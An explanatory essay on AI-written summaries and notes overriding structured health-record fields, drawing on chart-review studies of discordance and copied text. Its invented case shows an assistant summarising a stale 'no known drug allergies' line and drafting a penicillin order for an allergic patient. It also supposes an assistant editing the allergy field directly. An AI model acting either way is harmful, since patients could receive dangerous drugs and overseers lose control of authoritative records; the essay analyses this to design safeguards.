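# Keeping AI-written text from silently overriding authoritative records

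## Fields, notes and what a silent override is

Many organisations store the same fact both in a coded entry that software can act on and in prose that people read. Sometimes the two disagree, and someone who has seen only the prose will act on it. This problem is older than AI, but language models now write and summarise much of the prose, so an outdated or mistaken sentence can override a coded entry without anyone deciding that it should. Medicine is the natural place to study this because hospitals have kept coded data and free text side by side for decades, and researchers have spent much of that time counting the ways the two conflict.

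### What a health record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is the database and software in which a hospital or clinic keeps what its staff know about each patient. Part of the record consists of structured fields, each of which holds one value of a fixed type or from a fixed code list, such as an allergy entry or a dose. The rest is narrative, which is free text about the same facts, written by a person or a language model. ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI)*, the US government's list of health data for nationwide exchange, has separate classes for allergies, medications and laboratory results, and another for clinical notes, which it defines as "narrative patient data".

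HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, part of a standard for exchanging health data, lets an allergy entry hold a code for the substance, a rating of the potential harm (low, high or unable to assess), a date, the people involved, and a verification status whose options include "confirmed", "refuted" and "entered-in-error". The entry can also hold a free-text note, so a structured record can contain narrative. One of the codes means "No known drug allergies", which is a positive statement, whereas an empty list may mean that nobody asked.

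Roberts (2017), in *Language, Structure, and Reuse in the Electronic Health Record*, says that up to 70 percent of the information in the record is free text and gives reasons why forms have not replaced it. Coding places a patient in a group, which lets a computer count, sort and search. But a clinician can then record only what the form offers. Forms have no obvious field for a symptom that began "a few months ago" and is now "more or less resolved", or for how a particular person lives with a disease.

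Coded fields and free-text notes overlap less than one might expect. In *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) used software to extract clinical concepts (a disease, a drug, a test) from the notes of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners and look for coded entries of similar meaning. Only 13% of the concepts in the notes had a matching coded entry, and 42% of the coded concepts had a match in the notes. These figures measure shared subject matter. They cannot show how often notes and fields contradict each other, because the researchers excluded concepts with a qualifier such as "no" or "previously".

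### What software does with the fields

Programs mostly act on the coded half. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* describes two large Boston hospitals where software checks every prescribed drug against the patient's stored allergies. An alert appears if the drug matches an allergen exactly or belongs to the same group, so for a patient with a codeine allergy, an order for either codeine or oxycodone triggers one. A dose check similarly compares the number in the dose field with a limit, which may depend on the weight or kidney function in other fields. Billing uses codes for diagnoses and procedures.

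So these checks miss any fact that never reaches the field. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) describes a case from a Madrid hospital in which a patient with known hypersensitivity received amoxicillin and went into anaphylactic shock. Nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record, and no alert fired. Of the 223 patients in the study, five had a drug allergy that appeared only in free text. The researchers found no documented harm to those five, but an alert program would have had no field entry to check.

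### Where language models come in

AI scribes now listen to the consultation and use language models to draft the clinical note. Other language-model tools summarise the chart before the visit or propose orders for the clinician to sign.

This is now ordinary practice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), the record vendor Epic has 43.7% of the acute-care market, more than 300 health organisations use its AI chart summaries, and its note-drafting tool is live in more than 70 specialties. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company combined these functions in a product for outpatient visits in August 2026, and that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to adopt it. Epic describes a doctor there who asked for a summary just before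 a last-minute appointment and within seconds had the relevant points, each linked to its source note. For another patient, the assistant drafted orders for the medications mentioned in conversation. Billing has also begun to draw on prose. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* lists a feature that suggests a billing level from visit data, including free text in notes.

Epic says a clinician reviews the drafted notes and orders, so the model's text is meant to be advisory. Text is advisory when it may prompt a person to check or change a field but cannot change the field or be used in place of it. A value is authoritative when people and software must act on it until an authorised process changes it.

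### An invented patient

Ms Lind, her clinic and its software are invented. In 2019 she registers at the clinic, and a doctor correctly writes "no known drug allergies" in her first note. In 2022 she takes a penicillin and suffers anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can be fatal. The clinic then fills in her allergy field, recording a confirmed, high-risk allergy to penicillins with anaphylaxis as the reaction.

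In 2026 she comes in with a sinus infection and sees a doctor who has never met her. The clinic's AI assistant has summarised her chart, and one line of the summary reads "No known drug allergies", with a link to the 2019 note. If staff had pasted the sentence into later notes, as often happens, the link might lead to last month's note instead. The assistant listens to the consultation and drafts an order for amoxicillin, a penicillin.

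### Four conditions

Take one fact about one patient. A silent override of the authoritative field has happened when all of the following hold:

1. The field holds a value v.
2. The narrative asserts or implies a different value, v′ ≠ v, for the same fact.
3. A person or a program makes a decision that uses v′.
4. No logged event marks the conflict or changes the field.

For Ms Lind, v is "penicillins, anaphylaxis" and v′ is "no known drug allergies". The decision is to draft amoxicillin rather than another antibiotic. The log records that the assistant produced a summary and a draft, and it contains no sign of a problem.

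Implied contradictions have to count, because prose can contradict a field without mentioning its subject. "Finished her amoxicillin last spring without trouble" doesn't mention allergy, but a reader will still conclude that she tolerates penicillins. Whether a decision used v′ is harder to establish, since nobody logs which sentence a doctor had in mind. A workable test is to replace v′ with v in the prose and ask whether the decision would have been different. We can run this test on a program, but we mostly have to guess how a person would have decided.

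Several everyday events look similar but need different treatment. If an allergist tests Ms Lind, finds that she now tolerates penicillin, and changes the entry's status to "refuted", that is a correction. The field has a new value, the log records who changed it, and amoxicillin is a reasonable choice.

Or suppose a note adds that the 2022 reaction involved swelling of the lips ten minutes after the first tablet. This detail fits the field. But a note can fit one field and conflict with another. If the note described a mild rash, it would agree with the entry about the substance but not about the severity, and a doctor who relied on that description would be overriding the recorded severity.

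Leaving allergies out of a summary altogether is an omission rather than a silent override. It may do just as much damage, but software that compares sentences with fields will have no conflicting value to check. The distinction is less clear when the summary has the heading "Allergies" with a blank under it, because most readers will take that to mean "none".

A value in a note can also go stale. The 2019 sentence was true on the day the doctor wrote it, and it is harmless with its date attached. It becomes misleading when the summary restates it in the present tense without the date. Fields go stale too, and then a recent note may be better evidence.

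### Read path and write path

Ms Lind's allergy entry stays intact. The error affects the decision through the read path, in which a person or program relies on the narrative instead of checking the field.

Clinicians were relying on notes over structured records long before AI summaries existed, often for decent reasons. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* assessed software that helps doctors record diagnoses in coded form. Over 85% of the clinicians surveyed rated structured recording of problems, medications and allergies as important or very important. Yet they saw problem lists (the coded lists of a patient's diagnoses) as inaccurate and incomplete, so they often went by the free-text notes instead. Clinicians have little reason to maintain a list they ignore, so it gets worse. Allergies did better in that evaluation because clinicians found them easier to enter.

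The write path is the route by which a statement in the narrative becomes a new value in the field. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review of software that helps remove mistaken penicillin labels, gives a benign example in which a system detects that a patient took amoxicillin without a reaction during an earlier hospital stay and suggests downgrading the recorded allergy. Whether to permit such write-back is, in the review's words, "as much a governance question as a technical one".

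If Ms Lind's assistant had the same power, it could edit her allergy list to match its summary. The penicillin entry would disappear, and the allergy check would have nothing to match against for this order or any later one. Strictly speaking, this would not be a silent override if the system logged the change, but it could easily be worse, because every program that reads the field would treat the wrong value as authoritative. The usual safeguard is to let the assistant make only a proposal, a suggested change that the system keeps separate from the record until someone with authority accepts or rejects it. The formal rules on changing fields should specify who has that authority.

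### Authoritative does not mean true

Allergy fields are often wrong. Bakor and Ramírez note that many patients with a label for penicillin or a related antibiotic can take these drugs after proper evaluation, and that a label may date from a reaction many years ago whose details nobody recorded. Mistaken labels steer doctors away from the best antibiotic. Other fields can also be wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 56-year-old man whose coded problem list included a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. Someone had copied his wife's history into his record, and it stayed there for several years.

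It may be unclear which field is authoritative. The Madrid study compared the hospital's allergy list with the primary care list. Of the 223 patients, 94 had an allergy only on the hospital's list and 36 only on the primary care list. Another 88 had allergies on both, but for 12 of them the lists named entirely different drugs.

"Authoritative" therefore names a role that an organisation gives to one value. The reason to respect that role is practical. The allergy check reads the field, so a correction there takes effect everywhere the field is used, while a correction in a note helps only those who read the note. But this holds only if corrections get made. Software that blocked every change to a field would have kept the hysterectomy entry permanently, and software that let the newest prose override the field would result in Ms Lind being given amoxicillin. A design needs to protect fields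 and allow corrections, and HL7's standard provides for wrong entries with the statuses "refuted" and "entered-in-error".

### Where someone could have stopped it

The override in Ms Lind's case had to get past quite a few points:

- In 2022, when the clinic recorded the anaphylaxis, its software could have searched her older notes for statements about allergies and marked the 2019 sentence as out of date.
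- When the assistant gathered material for the summary, it could have taken the allergy line from the allergy field and ignored the notes on that subject.
- Having used the note anyway, it could have kept the date, or compared the finished sentence with the field and displayed both.
- The doctor could have opened the allergy list. Following the link would have helped less. It leads to the 2019 note, which really does contain the sentence, so the only warning there is the date.
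- Before drafting the order, the assistant could have looked up the field and proposed a different antibiotic.
- When the doctor signs, the ordinary allergy check runs, finds that amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin group, and shows an alert.

The alert is not a dependable last check. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at one large US academic medical centre in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Most of those overrides were probably sensible, since only 9.7% of the alerts involved a definite match between the drug and the recorded allergen. Ms Lind's alert would probably not be a definite match either, because her entry names a group of drugs and the order names one member of it.

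In those figures, "override" has its older meaning of a prescriber seeing an alert and clicking past it. If Ms Lind's doctor does this, the log will show that the order went against the allergy field, so the override is no longer silent, though Ms Lind may still take the drug. If the doctor relies on the summary and gives her a first dose from the clinic's cupboard before signing anything, no alert appears.

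## Chart reviews: how often notes and fields disagree, and which is right

Ms Lind's 2019 note was true when the doctor wrote it and became outdated later. Many real records contain discordance from the start, meaning that a field and the narrative beside it disagree about the same fact at the same time. Discordance is easiest to count in electronic prescriptions, because both versions are on one form and usually come from one person.

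### Two sets of instructions on one form

An electronic prescription typically has menus for dose, route and frequency, plus a box for instructions the menus can't express, such as keeping a tablet two hours apart from iron. The prescriber can also type a dose in the box, so the same prescription can have one capsule three times a day in the menus and two tablets three times a day in the box.

Palchuk, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, reviewed 2,914 prescriptions with free text and found a contradiction in 16.1% of them. They judged that 83.8% of the contradictions could lead to an adverse event and 16.8% to a severe one, meaning a hospital admission or death. About 79 prescriptions, just under 3% of the sample, therefore had a potentially severe conflict. Conflicts over doses, routes and complex regimens were the most dangerous. The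 ratings cover potential harm and don't count patients who were actually harmed.

Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009), in *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, looked for the same problem in two ways at a veterans' hospital in Houston. For four months, pharmacists reported the self-contradictory prescriptions they noticed, which were 532 of 55,992 new prescriptions (0.95%). The researchers also read a random 500 of the 157,055 prescriptions with a free-text comment. After they excluded nine for glucose-monitoring supplies, 26 of the remaining 491 (5.3%) contained a conflict. The pharmacists had reported none of the 26, according to a news account of the study, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Inconsistent communication within CPOE poses significant safety risks* (2009).

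Pharmacists may have caught some of these conflicts without the reports showing it, because 12 of the hospital's 45 pharmacists had not joined the study and the sample seems to have included refills, which the reporting scheme did not cover. Still, the hospital required a pharmacist to phone the prescriber if resolving a conflict would change the drug, dose, route or schedule, so one would expect at least a few of the 26 to appear in the reports. The researchers judged that 20.1% of all the errors they collected could have caused moderate to severe injury and that 29.4% would have been an inconvenience. Trainees had entered 59% of the conflicting orders. Anticoagulants carried by far the highest risk of serious harm, though the estimate is too imprecise to say how much higher (odds ratio 62, confidence interval 11 to 357).

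Prescribers elsewhere used the notes field much as those at the two hospitals did. In one week of November 2013, community pharmacies across the United States received more than three million electronic prescriptions with something in the notes field. Reviewers classified a random sample of 26,341 of these notes, from 492 software systems, and judged that 66.1% contained material that belonged in another field on the form. Most of this material didn't contradict anything. But 3,841 of the codes that the reviewers assigned marked patient directions that conflicted with the directions field, so 14.6% of the notes, or slightly fewer, had such a conflict. Another 745 codes marked requests to cancel a prescription, which prescribers put in notes because few systems supported the separate electronic message for cancellations.

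### A million prescriptions and five changes to the screen

The largest count comes from Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in eastern Massachusetts. In *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies*, Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues (2014) used a program to compare the free text with the fields in 960,000 prescriptions, 10,000 drawn from each month between 2004 and 2011. The program flagged discrepancies in 18.4% of them.

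The program flagged some prescriptions that had no conflict and missed some that did. To measure these errors, the researchers had two senior pharmacy students read 1,000 prescriptions. Of the prescriptions the program flagged, 84% had a real conflict (its precision), and it caught 76% of all real conflicts (its recall). We can use these figures to correct the headline rate. If 84% of the flags are right, the program correctly flagged 15.5% of prescriptions, and if those are 76% of all conflicts, the true rate is about 20%. The students counted 201 conflicts in the 1,000 prescriptions, so the correction looks sound.

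The network's developers had noticed the problem early and changed the prescribing screen several times to reduce it. Turchin and colleagues modelled the monthly number of conflicts around each change:

| Date | Change to the screen | Effect per month, in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | "As directed" added to the frequency menu | 195 fewer conflicts, after a five-month lag |
| January 2008 | Pop-up reminder when the cursor enters the free-text box | 145 fewer, at once |
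| November 2008 | New "Renew / Sign" button, unrelated to conflicts (the control) | No effect |
| June 2010 | Pop-up removed; box moved nearer the fields; cursor sometimes placed in the box | No significant effect |
| November 2010 | "As directed" added to the dose menu; cursor no longer placed in the box | No significant effect |

Two changes lowered the rate and none significantly raised it. The paper's discussion describes an increase after the pop-up was removed, but the model's estimate for June 2010 is a small decrease that could be chance. The developers changed three things that month, so their effects can't be separated. The study also had no comparison group, although the control button makes it less likely that just any change to the screen would have looked effective.

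The more successful of the two changes reduced conflicts partly by removing information from the fields. "As directed" can't contradict the free text, because it only refers the reader to it. The real instruction then exists only as prose, so a program can't check the daily total by multiplying dose by frequency. A hospital that tracked only discordance could reach zero by emptying its fields.

### Why the rates run from 1% to 20%

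Cochran, Klepser and colleagues, in *From physician intent to the pharmacy label*, supply one more set of figures. They followed 602 new prescriptions from three clinics and compared the prescriber's note in the chart with the electronic prescription. The two differed in 1.7%, 0.6% and 3.9% of cases at the three clinics. Set beside the other studies, this is a very low rate:

| Source | Prescriptions counted | How conflicts came to light | Rate |
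|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, reports | All new prescriptions | Pharmacists at work | 0.95% |
| Cochran and colleagues | New prescriptions at three clinics | Comparison of chart note and prescription | 0.6% to 3.9% |
| Singh and colleagues, sample | Those with a comment | Researchers reading | 5.3% |
| US notes, November 2013 | Those with a note | Reviewers reading | Up to 14.6% |
| Palchuk and colleagues | Those with free text | Manual review | 16.1% |
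| Turchin and colleagues | Those with free text, minus harmless phrases | Software | 18.4% |

Most of the spread in these rates comes from the denominator. A prescription with no free text cannot contradict itself, so a study that counts every prescription will report a much lower rate than one that counts only those with text. At the Houston hospital, 5.3% of prescriptions with comments had conflicts. When Singh and colleagues divided those conflicts by all prescriptions, the rate was about 1%, close to what the pharmacists had reported. Turchin and colleagues narrowed the denominator further by excluding 777,455 prescriptions whose text was one of 34 stock phrases, such as "take with food", that could not conflict with a field. Including them would lower the rate from 18.4% to about 17%, nearly the figure that Palchuk and colleagues obtained.

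The rates also depend on what each study counted as a mismatch. The Massachusetts program looked for mismatches in the drug's name, strength, form, route, dose and frequency, and in whether the patient should take it only as needed. Singh and colleagues also counted mismatches in quantity, number of refills and duration. Cochran and colleagues counted only unintended differences, and compared a prescription with a separate note rather than with a box on the same form, which gives the prescriber fewer chances to write the same instruction twice.

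A field can itself be free text, as the one for patient directions usually was in US prescriptions from 2013. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* describes a 140-character box and a coded alternative that few systems used. Many of the 3,841 conflicts were therefore between two pieces of free text, one of which had official standing because of the field it was in.

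The rate also varied by drug. In the Massachusetts data, the program flagged 96.8% of prescriptions for liquid iron and 95.0% of those for butorphanol, a painkiller. The likely cause is the form rather than careless prescribers. It probably offered no natural way to enter the dose, so anyone who prescribed these drugs had to explain it in the box.

### What happened to the conflicts

Turchin and colleagues reviewed clinical workflows and interviewed clinicians, and describe two main ways these conflicts arise. In the first, the prescriber accepts the default values in the fields and types the real instruction in the text box, so the text is right. This often happens because the dose changes over the course of treatment and the form for such regimens is slow to fill in. In the second, the field and text agree at first, but a later edit changes only one of them, so either could be right. A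 rule that always follows the field would therefore enforce many default values that no doctor chose.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which collects error reports from pharmacists, describes a prescription for Depakote, an anticonvulsant. The directions field listed five tablets "as directed", and the notes field divided them into one in the morning, one in the evening and three at bedtime. The pharmacy's computer copied only the directions field automatically. A technician retyped the notes but missed part of them, the pharmacist who checked the work did not notice, and the bottle went out with the wrong label. The patient had been on the drug for a long time and took it correctly anyway. In another report, the directions field listed gabapentin three times a day, but the note listed it twice a day for the first week. ISMP advises pharmacists who see two sets of directions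 to ask the prescriber before dispensing.

Such cases are valuable because the large counts include almost no information about what anyone did next. A chart review can show that a field and the narrative conflict, but rarely that someone acted on the narrative, so it cannot count silent overrides. The pharmacist may have followed the field, followed the text, or made a phone call without recording it. A reviewer also cannot assume that nobody noticed the conflict because there is no log entry.

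Cochran and colleagues also checked the pharmacy label, which records what the patient was told. The label differed from the electronic prescription in 4.2%, 0.9% and 1.5% of cases at the three clinics, so the pharmacy introduced about as many differences as the clinic had. AHRQ PSNet, summarizing the study, notes that the errors often occurred when prescribers had entered free-text instructions. But a label that differs from the prescription may be a mistake or a correction, and the rates alone don't distinguish the two.

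Visible conflicts may even do some good. Turchin and colleagues mention earlier research in which patients whose warfarin prescriptions contained contradictions may have had a lower risk of serious haemorrhage. They suggest that a pharmacist who notices the contradiction is more likely to counsel the patient. The finding is tentative and the explanation speculative, but if they hold, software that resolves the conflict and prints a single dose would remove the pharmacist's cue to talk to the patient.

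### Both sources against an expert

To find out which source is right, a researcher needs a third one. Chuang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?*, had specialists review the charts. They studied 4,542 visits from 2021 at two academic dental centres that used the same record software and list of diagnosis codes. At each visit, the patient's condition called for a periodontal diagnosis, which rates the gums on a scale from healthy or mildly inflamed to stage IV disease.

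The researchers took the coded diagnosis from the database and used a language model to extract the written one from the notes. Two board-certified periodontists, each with more than 15 years of experience, independently reviewed a random sample of about 20% of the charts, then discussed their differences until they agreed on one diagnosis for each chart. These charts had to include full gum measurements and recent X-rays so that the experts didn't have to rely on the original dentist's conclusion.

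Many visits had no diagnosis to compare:

| | Site 1 (2,055 visits) | Site 2 (2,487 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the field | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Diagnosis in the note | 84.5% | 34.7% |
| In both | 69.2% | 20.9% |
| In neither | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Field matches the experts | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| Note matches the experts | 50.9% | 51.6% |

Both sites used the same software, but notes were slightly more complete than fields at one and much less complete at the other. Completeness evidently depended more on local habits than on the format.

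The field and the note both contained a diagnosis at 1,941 visits. The stages matched at 1,654 of these visits and differed at 287 (14.8%). In 164 of the 287 conflicts, the stages differed by two or more. The field had the milder stage in 195 conflicts (67.9%) and the more severe one in 92.

Notes and fields each matched the experts' reference diagnosis only about half the time, and the notes' small lead was not statistically significant at either site. The lead was clearer on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large errors count much more than small ones. Notes scored 0.509 and 0.571 at the two sites and fields scored 0.361 and 0.320, so the notes' errors tended to be smaller.

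The data don't establish that the field understates the disease. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the record is "systematically milder than the disease in front of the clinician", but they did not have the experts judge the 287 conflicts one by one, and they say elsewhere in the paper that they cannot attribute the mismatches to either source. When the field is milder than the note, the field may be correct. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of charts, because a chart counted for a source only if that source contained a diagnosis.

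Field and note agreed at 85% of the visits where both existed, yet each was right only about half the time. If the accuracy figures apply to those visits too, both sources were right at no more than about half of them, and at least a third had the same wrong stage in both. Software that compares the two would miss these errors. Agreement between a field and a note is weak evidence that either is true, perhaps because the same dentist wrote both within a few minutes.

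A score of 50% is surprisingly low. This may be partly because the staging system was only a few years old in 2021, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that dentists were still learning it. Some of the errors attributed to the notes may also have come from the language model that read them, although it did well on stages when the researchers tested it. The 50% figure should not be assumed to hold for blood types or penicillin allergies.

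Turchin, Shubina and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Information Content of Structured and Narrative Text Data Sources*, used patients' blood pressure readings as the third source. In the records of 5,634 patients with diabetes and high blood pressure, they found 18,185 recorded increases in blood pressure treatment, of which only 30.9% appeared in both the notes and the medication fields. They had no list of true increases, so they checked whether blood pressure fell after the recorded ones. One additional increase per month, in either source, went with a monthly fall of 5 to 8 mm Hg in systolic pressure. Both sources were therefore recording real treatment changes, but most changes appeared in only one, so both sources need to be read. In the dental records, by contrast, the two sources usually agreed and were often wrong.

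### Lists against patients

Researchers have checked medication lists more directly, by asking patients what they take or testing their blood. The lists do badly.

A pharmacist can establish what a patient takes by going through all available sources with them. Hospitals call the result a best possible medication history. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* describes a randomised trial in which pharmacists did this for 224 patients at six clinics. Only 17 patients had a medication list with no discrepancies. Roughly half the patients had access to an application for correcting these lists, but it made no difference (7.5% of lists were fully accurate with it and 7.6% without). In *Assessing accuracy of an electronic provincial medication repository*, Price, Bowen and colleagues (2012) compared 1,215 such histories with British Columbia's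 dispensing record and found that 16% of the patients' profiles were accurate. A review panel considered 48% of the inaccurate profiles potentially significant for the patient's care.

Accuracy varied widely between the drugs in these totals. In British Columbia, the entry for ramipril, a blood pressure tablet, was accurate more than 90% of the time, while entries for insulin, warfarin, salbutamol and pain relief were inaccurate 80% to 85% of the time. Patients tend to take ramipril at a fixed dose. Doses of insulin and warfarin change between pharmacy visits, and people use inhalers and painkillers as needed, so a record of what the pharmacy dispensed cannot show their actual use.

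Ryan, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Medication adherence, medical record accuracy, and medication exposure in real-world patients*, tested leftover blood from 821 Cleveland Clinic patients for 38 drugs and compared the results with the patients' medication lists. In 46% of cases the drug was on the list and in the blood, in 23% it was in the blood but not on the list, and in 30% it was on the list but not in the blood. Here too, the results varied greatly by drug. Acetaminophen, an over-the-counter drug, was missing from the lists of 127 of the 175 patients who had it in their blood. Amlodipine, a prescription drug for blood pressure, was missing from the lists of 5 of the 68 who had it in their blood.

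Some of the 30% may not be errors. Some patients had stopped taking a drug that their doctor still wanted them to take, and some drugs leave the blood within hours. In the first case, the list correctly shows what the doctor prescribed but not what the patient takes. So anyone who calls a medication list authoritative has to say which of the two it is authoritative about. A note that reads "stopped her tablets in March" may not conflict with a field that lists the tablets as active.

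None of these three studies tested the notes alongside the lists, so we can't tell whether a note would have done better. We do know that notes contain many more adverse drug reactions than structured fields do. Software that searched notes for reactions to statins, a common class of cholesterol drugs, found them for 31,531 patients, only 9,020 of whom had a statin reaction in a structured field. The software had a precision of 91.9%, so false alarms explain little of the gap. The best predictor of a structured entry was whether clinicians had used a function that connected the medication list to the list of adverse reactions (odds ratio 48.6). As with the Massachusetts menus, a change in the software seems to have mattered a great deal, though clinicians who chose that function may already have been more conscientious.

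Diagnoses are less one-sided. Seinen and colleagues analysed Dutch general-practice records and found that 75% of coded conditions had a match somewhere in the patient's notes, while 36% of the conditions in the notes had a matching code.

### Does the field deserve its authority?

Fields are incomplete, sometimes because nobody filled them in and sometimes because no suitable field exists. *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in a German registry of 18,069 stroke patients. GPT-5.4 sorted the free-text entries, and its labels agreed closely with two clinicians' consensus on a held-out sample. For complications that had a matching field, the text added 1,345 instances to the 6,867 in the fields, an increase of 19.6%. The text also contained 7,546 instances of complications that had no field on the form, most often pneumonia, urinary infections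 and delirium.

A filled field can also be inaccurate or ambiguous. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a fixed menu leads clinicians to pick the closest fit rather than the right description, or to tick boxes out of fatigue. *Completeness and Interpretability of Inpatient Pharmacist Documentation for Patients With Physician-Documented Asthma*, an audit of 27 records, found a yes or no in every medication field, but the answers did not show whether the patient was currently taking the drug or when they had taken it. When the free text did not mention something, a reader could not tell whether the pharmacist had checked and found nothing or had never checked.

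Billing may also make coded fields less reliable. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, record systems often code details "to support billing instead of clinical activities". The magazine also quotes physicians Gordon Schiff and David Bates, who wrote in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that free text will often be "superior to point-and-click boilerplate" in capturing a patient's history. The billing complaint is plausible, but none of the studies above measured how many codes were wrong because of billing. Anyone designing an AI assistant should still ask why each field exists before treating it as a clinical fact.

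These findings show that structured data can't be assumed correct, but they don't show that notes should override it. In the dental study, always believing the note would have raised accuracy by a few percentage points at best, and at the second site 65% of visits had no diagnosis in the note. Notes do well in studies that count how many facts a source contains, which favor longer sources. *Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data* reports that software reading the notes was more sensitive than the codes registrars had assigned by hand, and attributes this partly to how long and repetitive notes have become. A source that mentions nearly everything will seldom miss a condition, but it may also mention conditions that the patient no longer has or never had.

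A better reply to the critics is that an organisation can assign authority field by field, according to how accurate each field is. Records of drugs that hospital staff have administered are a good candidate for high authority. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* compared such data with a manual check of 335 charts, for a group of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The data identified 99% of the patients who had received one of the drugs, and 97% of the patients identified had received one. The manual check used the same charts, so the study shows how well the data match the record, but not how well they match what patients were actually given. Even so, these figures are far higher than the 16% of profiles that were accurate in British Columbia. A list of over-the-counter painkillers should have much less authority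 than an administration record, and a recent conversation with the patient should probably outrank the list.

A correction to a field reaches every program that reads that field, but a patient's medications may be recorded in several separate systems. *Which Medication Is the Patient Taking at Admission to the Emergency Ward?* compared three medication records for 168 people admitted to a Swedish emergency ward in 2008. The hospital's admission chart differed from the national register of dispensed drugs, in ways that could matter clinically, for 79% of patients, and from the general practitioner's record for 82%. Correcting one of the three records leaves the others unchanged, so the benefit depends on the organisation having decided which list is the master and connected the others to it.

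An assistant that finds a conflict should therefore ask someone who can find out which version is right, roughly as ISMP asks pharmacists to do, and not presume that it is the field. Chuang and colleagues likewise propose an alert that shows the dentist both stages while the patient is still in the chair. At their two centres, this would have meant 287 questions in a year. Prescribers at Partners HealthCare wrote about nine million eligible prescriptions with free text in eight years, and a discordance rate of 18.4% would mean about 200,000 conflicts a year there. If the harm ratings of Palchuk and colleagues apply, about one in six of those conflicts could put a patient in hospital or worse, and an assistant would need a way to identify them before interrupting anyone.

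## Copied text: how common it is and what harm it has done

A mistaken sentence in a clinical note can outlast a contradictory prescription, which does harm once or until it runs out. Staff often write new notes by reusing earlier ones, so the sentence can last for years, and each reuse gives it a new date and sometimes a new author.

### One observation, many notes

Copy-forward means reusing text from an earlier note in a new one. Clinicians can copy and paste a passage, or use a command that carries over a whole note for them to update. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) use "copy-forward" only for the whole-note command. Templates fill in part of a note automatically, either with values from the database, such as this morning's blood results, or with stock wording, such as a description of a normal lung examination.

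Copied text can make one observation look like several. Suppose ten later notes repeat the sentence about allergies that a doctor wrote for Ms Lind in 2019. A new doctor finds eleven signed statements and may well assume that several colleagues asked her, which would be strong evidence. In fact the ten copies add no evidence to the original, and some of them may be dated after her reaction in 2022. A template can also supply a normal finding that nobody observed.

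*Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, a systematic review by Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), describes a physician who told the family of a comatose patient that the patient had recently had surgery. The phrase "postoperative day 2" had appeared in the daily notes for five and a half weeks.

The review also covers a study of diabetes patients that comes close to measuring how reliable copied text is as evidence. Each additional freshly written account of diet or exercise advice per month was associated with patients reaching their blood sugar target at over four times the rate (hazard ratio 4.35). Copied accounts showed no such association. Perhaps many of them recorded advice that nobody gave that day, though doctors who write fresh accounts may also be better at giving advice.

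### How much of the record is copied

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104,456,653 notes that the Penn Medicine health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020. Their program marked any ten consecutive words as duplicates if the same sequence appeared earlier in the note or in an earlier note about that patient. It marked 50.1% of the 33 billion words. The most recent match came from the same author for 54.1% of the duplicated text and from someone else for the rest.

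The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but the method probably exaggerates the rise. The collection starts in January 2015, so the program could compare a note from that spring with only a few months of earlier notes and would have counted anything copied from 2014 as new. It could compare a note from 2020 with at least five years of earlier notes.

Some of the rise is probably real, because a study using a different method also found one. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used logs from Epic's software that record the origin of every character in a note. In one intensive care unit, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Senior doctors' notes were much shorter, and their copied share did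 not change.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had earlier used the same kind of log on 23,630 hospital progress notes. Their conference abstract, *How Original*, reports that the average note was 18% typed, 50% copied and 33% imported. Imported text is either supplied by a template or pulled by it from the database. Fierce Healthcare's *UCSF Medical Center study* gives the final figures as 18%, 46% and 36%. Separating copied from imported text is useful because an imported blood result may be only hours old, while a copied assessment is old unless someone has edited it.

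*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* used a narrower comparison, checking each note only against the same author's previous note on that patient. Each method has its own blind spots:

| Method | What counts as copied | What it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-word matching (Steinkamp and colleagues) | Any ten-word run found in earlier text about the patient | Misses paraphrases and short phrases; may count shared template wording as copying |
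| Match with the author's previous note (*Length and Redundancy*) | Words in the same order as in that note | Misses text from colleagues and from older notes |
| Character log (UCSF; Grattan and colleagues) | Characters the author pasted or carried forward | Misses old text that someone retypes; counts a new X-ray report as copied if someone pastes it in |

The Penn program would detect a copy of "No known drug allergies" only if the words around it matched too, because the phrase is only four words long.

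Different definitions of copying also explain why older estimates vary so much. Among the studies that Tsou and colleagues reviewed, one required 40 identical consecutive words and found copying in 9% of notes. Another counted any intensive care note with at least 20% copied text, and 82% of residents' notes qualified.

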